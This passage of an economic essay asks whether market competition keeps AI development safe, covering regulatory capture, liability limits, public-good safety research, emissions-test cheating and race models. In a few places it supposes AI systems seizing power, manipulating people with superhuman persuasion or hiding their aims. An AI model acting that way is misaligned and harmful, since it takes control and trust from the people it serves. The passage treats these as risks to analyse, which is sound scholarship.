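Thierer has also helped shape policy. According to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he suggested to a House committee in April 2025 that Congress consider a moratorium on AI regulations, modelled on an earlier ten-year moratorium on certain internet taxes. Soon afterwards another House committee advanced a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

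The Trump administration shares much of this outlook. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and told agencies to remove obstacles to American dominance in AI. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized regulation in general, but it did not leave safety entirely to the market, since it also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework. Longe (2026), in *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong*, lists its seven areas as child protection, community safeguards, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce development and federal preemption (federal law overriding state law). Catastrophic risk is not one of them. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* also supports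 the framework, and interprets it as starting from the premise that innovation should generally be "permissionless". In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Republican leaders gave a different reason for acting on the framework, saying that Congress had to act to "beat China in the global AI race".

These are arguments for speed and national power, not for the view that competition makes AI safe. Even the voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors.

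### Knowledge and capture

Andreessen and Thierer both argue that regulators know too little. In his manifesto, Andreessen appeals to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner could collect the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. In Hayek's view, prices combine that knowledge, because each person's offer reflects what that person knows and wants. Thierer focuses more on learning by trial and error, which he considers necessary because nobody can list every risk of a new technology in advance. He argues that requiring permission first prevents this learning.

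Regulators may be biased as well as ignorant. In a post excerpted in *Hanson on Regulatory Bias*, Robin Hanson observes that regulations tend to hold new practices to a higher standard than old ones, and machines to a higher standard than people, even when the consequences look similar. If so, a regulator might block a driverless car that was safer than the average driver.

Hayek's argument works for knowledge that affects what people will pay. The chance that a model helps a stranger make a virus has little effect on the model's price, because most of the people at risk are not buying it. Regulators know less than developers, but ordinary customers know even less, and a regulator can order a company to hand over its test results. Sometimes even the developer does not understand its own model, so there is no hidden knowledge for a decentralised system to use. Hayek's argument is a good reason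 to avoid detailed technical rulebooks that will soon be out of date, but it supports markets only where buyers can recognise the harm and suffer it themselves.

Another worry is capture, in which firms bend their regulator's rules to their own benefit. Andreessen borrows a story about American Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because it eliminated their legal competitors. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about the risks, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a licensing system that keeps out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. He says the same thing happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress passed a law to restrain banks that were "too big to fail" and those banks grew much larger.

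Thierer has better evidence. He says the Federal Communications Commission allocated broadcasting licences in the 1950s in a way that kept DuMont from becoming a national television network. There was no fourth national network until Fox, thirty years later. Broadcasters later lobbied against cable and satellite. He also cites a European Commission estimate that one requirement of its AI Act, a quality management system, would cost a firm roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain. Those costs might matter to a start-up but would hardly affect a frontier developer.

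Regulatory capture is a real danger, and it is greatest when regulators decide who may enter a market, as they would if developers needed a licence to train AI models. But governments can write safety rules that apply only to the most expensive models, which start-ups do not build. Airline deregulation showed that a government can also abolish the rules that protect incumbents while keeping those that protect passengers.

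Companies also lobby against regulation. When the House committee advanced its moratorium on state laws, the technology trade group NetChoice applauded the move and praised "permissionless innovation". If industry influence discredits a rule, it should also cast some doubt on a decision not to regulate.

Regulatory capture is an argument about government failure, and it doesn't show whether a market without capture would be safe. A cartel of protected AI companies would charge more and innovate less, but if high margins keep firms honest, as in Klein and Leffler's model, it might have a stronger reason than competing firms to avoid a scandal.

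### Concentrated power and rival AIs

Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he fears whoever gets to decide what it may say. He also thinks enforcing a ban would take a world government that monitored every computer. Thierer likewise rejects mass surveillance as a way to control AI. These are serious objections to a global ban, but much weaker ones to requiring a few large companies to test their models.

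Private companies can concentrate power too. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that automation could transfer more and more wealth and influence to the owners of AGI. Andreessen replies that owners grow richest by selling to as many people as possible. In the manifesto, he cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that creators of technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. But a company that shares a model's benefits with a billion customers can still control how the model behaves and change that overnight. Open-source AI is Andreessen's better answer, since users hold their own copies.

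If many people own powerful AIs, those AIs might also restrain one another. This decentralisation argument does offer a mechanism for safety, since an AI that tried to seize power would face thousands of others working for people who wanted to stop it. Andreessen's proposal to use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence relies on the same idea.

Sotala and Yampolskiy saw that AIs meant to restrain other AIs have to be safe themselves. Suppose there are ten equally powerful systems, each with an independent 80% chance of being safe, and the safe ones can contain the rest if they number at least six. The chance of a good outcome is then about 97%, compared with 80% for a single system. If each has only a 50% chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome falls to about 38%, which is worse than the 50% for a single system. If attack is so much easier than defence that one unsafe system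 is enough for disaster, all ten have to be safe, and even at 80% each, the chance of that is about 11%.

AI systems may also be less independent of one another than this argument assumes. Developers use similar training methods and data, so their models may share the same flaw, and ten models with the same flaw protect against it no better than one. Competition between machines does not guarantee that they will protect people, either. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the "flash crash" of 2010, to which rapid automated trading contributed. Competition among the many trading programs in that market did not keep it stable.

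The decentralisation argument therefore works best if the problem of making a single AI safe is already mostly solved and defence is not much harder than attack. Competition could then catch the occasional failure.

### The cost of delay

Regulation can also kill people by delaying things that would have saved them. Andreessen calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". Thierer points to lost products, higher prices and slower growth. He cites environmental review in the United States, where a full assessment takes 4.5 years on average and small groups can use the process to block projects. He expects compulsory audits of algorithms to become similarly slow and easy to obstruct.

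These harms are easy to overlook, since nobody can name the patient whom an uninvented drug would have cured. But Andreessen compares them with a risk that he has already set at zero. Suppose AI would have prevented every death during a year's delay, about 60 million in all. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points.

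The dispute then depends on whether a delay would lower the risk at all. Thierer's argument here is stronger than Andreessen's, because a country that pauses alone may be no safer. His argument is weaker against rules that cause little delay, such as a duty to report accidents.

A government that spent heavily on its own AI programme and ignored every risk would avoid delay just as well as a free market would, so the harm of delay isn't a reason to favour markets in particular either.

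### Hanson on law and property

Hanson offers a different reason for not trying to control what AIs value. People already live among strangers whose values they do not share, and they manage because the law allows trade and punishes theft. In a 2009 blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income", though they would no longer be at the centre of events.

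Hanson's proposal is clever in having humans and robots share one legal system. Robots that seized human property would weaken the rules that protect their own, so they might leave it alone out of self-interest. But legal systems have often protected one group's property while letting its members rob another, and robots much stronger than people might be able to do the same. Hanson's argument also assumes that robots obey the law. Making them do so even when they could get away with breaking it is itself a safety problem.

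The future Hanson describes also requires people to have an income. Andreessen thinks they can earn one, because comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage means two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specializes in what it gives up least to produce.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this guarantees some wage but not a living wage. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or do 20 translations in an hour, while a person can do one of either. The machine gives up five reports for each translation it does and the person gives up only one, so the person should translate. But if an hour of machine time costs $1, a machine translation costs five cents, so nobody will pay the person more than five cents an hour, which may not be enough to buy food.

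British working horses were once in this position. After the internal combustion engine arrived, every horse could still have been kept in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed, and their numbers collapsed. Unlike horses, people can own things, so Hanson relies on savings rather than wages. That helps people who own land or shares when machines take over most work, but those who own nothing would need support from charity or taxes.

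Sotala and Yampolskiy also reply that property rights do not prohibit manipulation. A machine that never stole anything could still persuade people to sell their assets cheaply, or to vote for laws that favoured machines. People could end up with nothing even if every transaction were voluntary and legal. Ordinary markets depend on buyers and sellers having roughly comparable judgment, or on consumer law when they do not, and superhuman persuasion would make the gap between them much larger.

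### Public money and a steered market

The law professor John McGinnis opposes government regulation of AI development but wants public funding for research into safe AI. This avoids much of the problem of regulatory capture and delay, since a grant does not keep start-ups out of the market or make anyone wait for permission. By calling for public funding, he also concedes that companies left to themselves would do too little safety research. But developers would not have to use the results, and they can ignore a safe design if it costs more or works less well.

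Wood would go further and steer the market itself. In Transpolitica's version of his case, he gives four reasons why the careless robot maker might not go bankrupt:

1. A robot with a long record of kindness could fail badly in a new situation.
2. A less reliable robot could sell because it was cheaper.
3. Some customers want products that harm people, including tools for spying, deception and killing.
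4. A product could please its maker, buyer and users while damaging everyone else.

The first reason is the most damaging to the market argument in the case of AI, because it applies even if customers care only about safety. Customers can reward only a good safety record, and that record may not cover the situation that matters.

Wood is equally sceptical of Kurzweil's hope that people will stay in control by merging with machines. He suggests that if AI became a thousand times smarter, a person linked to it might become only ten times smarter, because the biological brain would be a bottleneck. A person who gained superhuman intelligence would be at least as dangerous as an equally intelligent machine, since people hold grudges and pursue vanity projects.

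He still thinks markets can speed up the development and adoption of beneficial AI if they are "constrained and steered" by a set of guidelines he calls the Singularity Principles. Thierer's objections apply to this proposal as much as to any other regulation, since somebody has to interpret the principles and could do so slowly or in favor of large firms.

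## Why would firms spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders?

Wood's last reason why the careless robot maker might survive was that a product can please its maker, buyer and users while damaging everyone else. That damage is an externality. The firm's owners can cause it without wishing anyone harm, simply by leaving it out of their calculations.

Critics of free-market optimism expect AI developers to invest too little in preventing harm to outsiders. Safety investment here means the money or computing power a developer uses, or the delay it accepts, to make harm less likely or less severe. The provider in Tsoy's model already invests less in safety than would be best for its own industry, even before counting harm to outsiders.

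### A firm's choice of safety spending

Suppose a firm spends *x* on preventing a disaster. The chance of the disaster is then *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If the disaster happens, the firm itself loses *L*, made up of lost customers, damages it has to pay and its own ruined property. A firm that cares only about money chooses *x* to minimise its total expected cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the same sum to define the efficient level of care, but counts the whole harm as the loss, whoever suffers it. The firm's problem and society's therefore differ only in the value of *L*.

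A convenient formula for the risk is *p*(*x*) = *p*₀ · exp(−*kx*). Here *p*₀ is the risk if the firm spends nothing, and *k* measures how well the spending works. At *k* = 1 per $1 billion, each further billion removes about 63% of whatever risk is left. One more dollar lowers the firm's expected loss by *k* · *p*(*x*) · *L*, so the firm goes on spending until that product falls to 1. The risk it leaves in place is then

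*p* = 1 / (*kL*)

as long as it spends anything. It spends nothing if *L* is below 1 / (*kp*₀), because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. They assume a starting risk of 10%, *k* = 1 per $1 billion, and a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm in total.

| Loss the firm counts | Safety spending | Risk left | Expected harm to the world |
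|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | nothing | 10% | $500 billion |
| $50 billion | $1.6 billion | 2% | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | $5 billion |
| $5 trillion (the whole harm) | $6.2 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion |

A firm that can lose at most $50 billion bears only a hundredth of a $5 trillion harm, so it leaves a hundred times as much risk as it should. Spending another $4.6 billion would reduce the expected harm by $99 billion, or more than $20 for every dollar spent. The firm won't spend it, because nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

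In the formula, the remaining risk does not depend on the starting risk. If the technology were twice as dangerous to begin with, the firm would spend about $0.7 billion more and stop at the same 2% risk. A developer whose safety budget grows every year may therefore only be keeping pace with more dangerous products.

The difficulty of the safety problem matters more. If each dollar spent on safety were a fifth as effective, the right amount to spend would rise to about $23 billion, but the firm with $50 billion at stake would spend nothing.

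The model also shows why optimists care so much about the overlap between safety and usefulness. If every dollar of safety work brought back 90 cents in extra sales, it would cost the firm only 10 cents on net. The firm would then spend $3.9 billion and leave a risk of 0.2%, a tenth of the earlier figure. But this applies only to safety work that customers will pay for. If a safeguard protects strangers and annoys customers, the firm loses sales on top of paying for the safeguard, so it stops spending sooner.

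### Bankruptcy and extinction

Courts can make a firm count harm to outsiders by ordering it to pay for the damage, but no firm can pay more than it has. Shavell calls an injurer judgment proof if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. He points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a debt of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a debt of $30,000. Limited liability further protects shareholders, who can lose the value of their shares but not their houses. In the example, victims with claims of $5 trillion against a firm worth $50 billion would receive one cent on the dollar.

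Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for every accident it causes. Shavell shows that under this rule, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, while above some level of assets, an injurer takes more care the more assets it has. The table follows the same pattern, which is a reason to prefer rich developers to poor ones.

Judgment-proof firms also take up activities they should leave alone. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The firm with $50 billion at stake expects the venture to cost it $2.6 billion, made up of $1.6 billion for safety and $1 billion for the 2% chance of losing everything. It will build any AI system that earns more than that, even though the expected harm to the world is $100 billion.

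An optimist could answer that outsiders also receive benefits the firm isn't paid for. If those benefits were worth $200 billion, the world would be better off with the system than without it. That is a good reason to build the system, but it doesn't justify the low safety spending, because the world would be even better off if the firm provided the same benefits and spent another $4.6 billion on safety.

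Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Meeting the standard removes its liability, so some firms will meet it even though they could not pay for the full harm. In the example, a firm with $50 billion would not, because meeting the proper standard would cost it $6.2 billion and carrying on as before costs $2.6 billion. It would need about $1.8 trillion at stake before compliance was cheaper. The advantage of negligence may also not hold in general. Shavell assumes that care takes effort, not money, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability induces more care than negligence does when care must be paid for in cash, as most safety work at an AI company would be.

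A company can also become too important for a government to let it fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit, warns that critical sectors may come to depend on a few AI developers. If those developers expect a rescue, they have less to lose and may take more risks, though the report calls the evidence for this effect mixed.

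A developer's financial reason to prevent human extinction is no stronger than its reason to prevent an accident just large enough to bankrupt it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes that affect around a tenth of humanity, from which the rest could recover, from existential ones that permanently end or cripple civilisation. After a recoverable catastrophe, a court might still strip the developer of everything it owned. After extinction, there would be no court and nobody to sue. In either case the developer would lose its whole value, as it would in an ordinary bankruptcy.

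### Harms that never reach the firm's accounts

Developers can also avoid paying for much smaller harms. In the second edition of the international report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. They argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is a system that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

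Each of these features lowers *L*. A diffuse harm might cost a hundred million people $50 each, or $5 billion in total, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $50.

Firms spend less to prevent losses that come later because they discount future costs. At 10% a year, a loss of $50 billion ten years from now counts as about $19 billion today. The firm in the example would cut its safety spending from $1.6 billion to about $0.7 billion, leaving a risk of 5.2% instead of 2%. According to the 2025 report, uncertainty adds to the problem, since the firm has to pay for precautions now and cannot be sure what they will save later.

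Difficulty in tracing harm can weaken a firm's incentive to prevent it as much as the prospect of bankruptcy does. Legal scholars have often treated injurers who cannot pay and those who are never identified as one problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose to separate them. The distinction matters for AI because even a very rich developer escapes liability if nobody can connect it to the damage. If the firm with $50 billion at stake had a one-in-five chance of being found out, its expected loss from a disaster would fall to $10 billion, and it would spend nothing on safety.

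Bengio and colleagues explain why it may be hard to trace an injury to the party that caused it. Several parties share responsibility for an AI product, including the model's developer, the company that builds an application on it and the user. Outsiders rarely have full information about how the developer managed its risks, so they struggle to link an injury to a particular design choice. AI agents that act with little human oversight add to the uncertainty. Existing law on injuries, crimes and contracts covers AI companies, but how well it will work remains unclear.

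### Safety research as a public good

Even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would have too little reason to do safety research that also benefits its rivals. If a developer discovers how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims and publishes the method, other firms can use it without paying, and one firm's use doesn't prevent another's. Economists call something with these two properties a public good.

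Suppose five developers could each avoid $400 million in expected losses if one of them completed a research project costing $1 billion. The project is worth $2 billion to the five together, but any developer that paid for it alone would be $600 million worse off. If they split the cost equally, each would gain $200 million. Each would gain still more if the other four paid, so an agreement to share the cost could easily fail. A developer that funded the project alone could keep its discovery secret, but then its rivals' systems would be as dangerous as before.

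The problem does not affect all safety work. A developer that tests its own model gets most of the commercial benefit. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that some safety research also makes models more capable, and a developer has a selfish reason to fund that research. The incentive is weakest for research that only prevents harm to outsiders. McGinnis's proposed public grants would suit this research well.

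Companies pay for some research that others can use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of developers' published safety policies, reproduces Amazon's statement that it supports academic work on alignment techniques and publishes its own findings at safety conferences. The passage gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether this spending is enough.

### Evidence on AI companies

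The theory predicts underinvestment, but the 2025 international report acknowledged that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". It relied on economic theory and on other industries, including early commercial airlines, which sometimes cut corners on safety when margins were thin. It also acknowledged that damage to a company's reputation could give it a stronger long-term reason to invest in safety than short-term competition would suggest. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still found only limited evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

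Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has since modelled how a developer should divide its computing power between safety research, research on more capable models, and customers. Gan starts with 5% for safety, 50% for capability research and 45% for customers. These shares are assumptions taken from a scenario, not measurements from a real company. Gan also cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure does not separate safety from capability research.

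Gan's model has a regulator who minimises the chance of catastrophe while limiting what customers lose. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose about two months' worth of services over an 18-month period. This suggests that more safety research could benefit society overall even when customers lose a good deal. However, the initial chances of catastrophe are inputs to the model, and Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario.

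The other figures Gan cites are a pledge and a recommendation, so they don't measure what developers spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI aligned. In 2024 Bengio and a different group of co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Even a published safety budget would not show whether a developer spends too little. Spending of $1.6 billion is far too little in the example if the disaster would do $5 trillion of harm, and exactly right if it would do $50 billion. To show underinvestment, a researcher would also need to know how much risk each dollar removes and how large the harm could be, which is what people disagree about most. The case that AI developers spend too little on protecting outsiders is therefore mainly theoretical, and it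 supports the claim that they underspend much better than it supports any estimate of how much.

### Vehicle inspections in New York

There is better evidence from vehicle emissions testing. Many American states license private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The driver wants to pass, and most of the people who breathe the exhaust are strangers. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010 to study whether competition made the garages more lenient.

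Garages have good reason to please drivers. Drivers whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer can bring in thousands of dollars of repair work. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less.

About 93% of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so with one more competitor, roughly one in every 80 cars that would have failed passed instead.

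Busy areas might simply have cleaner cars or better mechanics, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. They found three:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the city police, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
- A mechanic can wipe the fault codes from a car's computer, but this also resets indicators that recover only after a good deal of driving. The rules allowed two unset indicators in cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one in newer cars, which made the trick easier with older cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
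- Competition had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

New garages responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers, and most closed within two years.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a nearby competitor, adding about 2% to the roughly two million failures that occurred. They suggest the extra pollution could equal that of a million additional cars, but this assumes the wrongly passed cars were among the dirtiest on the road.

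Competition did not wreck airline safety after deregulation, yet it seems to have made emissions tests worse. Garages and airlines both fear losing customers, but an airline's passengers are the likely victims of its mistakes, while a driver benefits when a garage cheats on the test. Lenient garages would have done better than strict ones by Kurzweil's standard of market acceptance, because drivers freely chose them.

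Bennett and colleagues warn that they cannot definitively call the link causal, because garages choose where to open. Garages may also have been more lenient because the fixed price left them fewer honest ways to compete. But all this happened even though the state was policing the market. In 2010 its inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 audits, suspended 109 licences and revoked 66.

Competition need not have this effect. In the model in *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023), a market with many small firms resists misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by serving a niche, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. The first condition gives little reassurance about frontier AI, because a few very large companies develop it. The second might help with harms that immediately disgust people, but less with a small increase in the chance of a distant disaster.

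### Could outsiders pay for more safety?

Defenders of markets have a well-known answer to externalities. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who cause harm can bargain with those who suffer it. If legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will agree on any change that creates more benefit than cost, whoever holds the rights at the start. For example, a town might pay a factory to filter its smoke.

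In the worked example, outsiders could gain far more from such a deal than they would pay. The firm would have to spend another $4.6 billion, but it would save almost $1 billion of its own expected losses, so it should accept about $3.6 billion. Split among eight billion people, that is 45 cents each, and they would avoid about $98 billion of expected harm, or roughly $12 each.

Nobody could make this deal in practice. Collecting 45 cents from everyone on Earth would cost far more than 45 cents per person, and each person would be just as safe if only the others paid. The buyers could not easily check whether the firm had spent the money well. Other companies could threaten to be careless unless they were paid too. People not yet born could not take part.

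Giving the right to the public instead would not help much, because a developer would need permission from everyone it put at risk, and any one of them could hold out for a huge sum. Coase knew that bargaining takes time and money, and his argument works best for a few neighbours with a visible problem. A government could bargain on behalf of millions, but it would have to raise the money through taxes or impose conditions on developers, and neither is a free-market solution.

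### Developers would die too

Another reply applies only to the worst disasters. The people who run an AI company live on the same planet as everyone else, so they do have a powerful personal reason not to destroy it. This makes extinction different from ordinary pollution, which a factory owner can escape by moving upwind.

The model can include this motive. Suppose 5,000 people control or work for the firm, and each values their own life at $10 million. Together they would lose another $50 billion, which doubles the firm's *L* to $100 billion. The firm would then spend $2.3 billion on safety instead of $1.6 billion, cutting the risk from 2% to 1%.

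If everyone else's life is worth the same as a developer's, human extinction would cost $80,000 trillion. The right amount to spend on safety would then be about $16 billion, which would leave a risk of about one in 80 million. That risk figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that safety spending keeps working equally well at extremely low levels of risk. But the calculation shows how little of the loss comes from the deaths of the developers themselves, who are 5,000 of the world's eight billion people.

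Many developers also care about their families and about strangers, which would raise their spending further. But that concern comes from their characters rather than from market incentives, and in a market someone without it can just as easily end up in charge of a firm.

The rewards are also much less evenly shared than the danger. An ambitious founder might accept a 1% chance of death for a vast fortune and a place in history, while everyone else would face the same risk without those rewards. A founder who believes a rival would soon cause the same disaster anyway has even less reason to hold back.

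## Does competition between developers push safety down?

A founder who expects a rival to cause the same disaster anyway is already thinking in terms of a race. *Race dynamics* are the pressure on rival developers to cut safety investment because being first brings an advantage. This pressure adds to the problem of harm to outsiders. A firm that ignores outsiders still takes the precautions that protect its own business, but a firm in a race may give up some of those too.

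### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

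The capability range, μ, determines how much skill matters. If μ is 10, a team's score depends mostly on its skill, which is drawn at random between 0 and 10. Dropping every precaution adds only one point, so it rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, teams differ so little in skill that the winner depends almost entirely on which team takes fewer precautions.

The model also includes a measure of how much the teams mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, so it doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

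Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Here all teams choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

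- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, since the winner's AI works with probability *s* and a rival's success would have cost it *e*. The gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

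*s* = μ / (*ne*)

or 1 if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team with no rivals would choose total safety. Halving the enmity to 0.5 makes two teams completely safe and raises the level for five teams to 0.4.

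The two teams gain nothing from the risks they take. Each wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, but now half of the wins end in disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more, and the race becomes more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful but weak ones gamble. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough that the runner-up will not try to overtake it. That level is the gap between the two teams divided by *e*, so a close race is a dangerous one. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *e* = 1:

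| Teams | Capability range (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

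The model shows how a race could make every team reckless, but it assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, and that each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators.

### Why drug makers don't race to the bottom

Drug makers also gain a lot from reaching the market first, yet they put new medicines through years of trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) identify three things that normally give companies an incentive to be careful: market forces, liability law and regulation. In the case of drug makers, doctors can stop prescribing a drug that harms people, injured patients can sue, and a regulator can keep an untested drug off the market. A company that skipped the trials would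 therefore save little time and could lose a lot of money.

Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies have the same incentives to be safe as companies in other industries, but that these incentives appear to be weaker. Competition could weaken them further by making speed more valuable. The drug industry is an awkward example for free-market optimists. It shows that companies can compete fiercely and still test their products carefully, but they do so under some of the strictest regulation of any product.

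If AI companies would rather take more care than the race allows, as Askell and colleagues believe many would, they have what economists call a collective action problem. All of them would be better off if all were careful, but each is tempted to speed up. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- Companies trust one another to be careful too.
- They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
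- A careful company loses little if its rivals turn out to be careless.
- A careless company gains little from the others' restraint.
- They all lose a lot if nobody is careful.

To improve these conditions, they suggest that companies correct misconceptions about AI development, work together on research problems, open more of their work to oversight and reward those who meet ethical and safety standards. They treat companies as purely profit-seeking only as a worst case, since employees and managers often care about the effects of what they build. They also warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a developer that is sure its rivals care only about money has less reason to trust them, and distrust helps drive a race.

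### Can fear of disaster restrain rivals?

A disaster that ruins one developer may ruin its competitors too, which gives all of them a selfish reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when that reason is strong enough to make them do so. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment and can respond to each other. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Firms *race* if they develop at top speed and *pace* if they keep level with the threshold.

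The following figures are an illustration. Suppose a year of development at top speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. The safety threshold rises half as fast as top speed, and the risk above it is the same at any distance. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of 5% a year, which is half the difference between 20% and 10%. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10% a year, because its rival goes on taking its business. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three cases:

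| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| From 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

When the yearly risk of disaster is in the middle range, both firms would earn more if both slowed down, but neither wants to slow down unless the other does. Trust between them can solve that problem. When the risk is below 5%, trust doesn't help, because racing is more profitable for each firm even after it accounts for the chance of its own ruin. Profit-seeking firms would therefore still race at a yearly risk of 4%, even though a disaster becomes more likely than not after about 17 years of racing.

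Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster. It is also easier when firms are more patient, as in Klein and Leffler's model of reputation. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, but they note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about harm to society.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because developers usually have more capable models than the ones they have released, so a firm could break an agreement and build up a lead before its rival noticed. In the example, with a discount rate of 30% a year and a yearly risk of 7%, the two firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is at most about two years. At a yearly risk of 5.5%, the limit is about five months. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their internal progress.

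Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns it is behind can gamble but cannot punish a rival. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's cheating by racing, and that threat deters cheating. Real developers watch one another for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to whether monitoring would support an agreement. Without an agreement, news that a rival is close behind could still make both sides more reckless.

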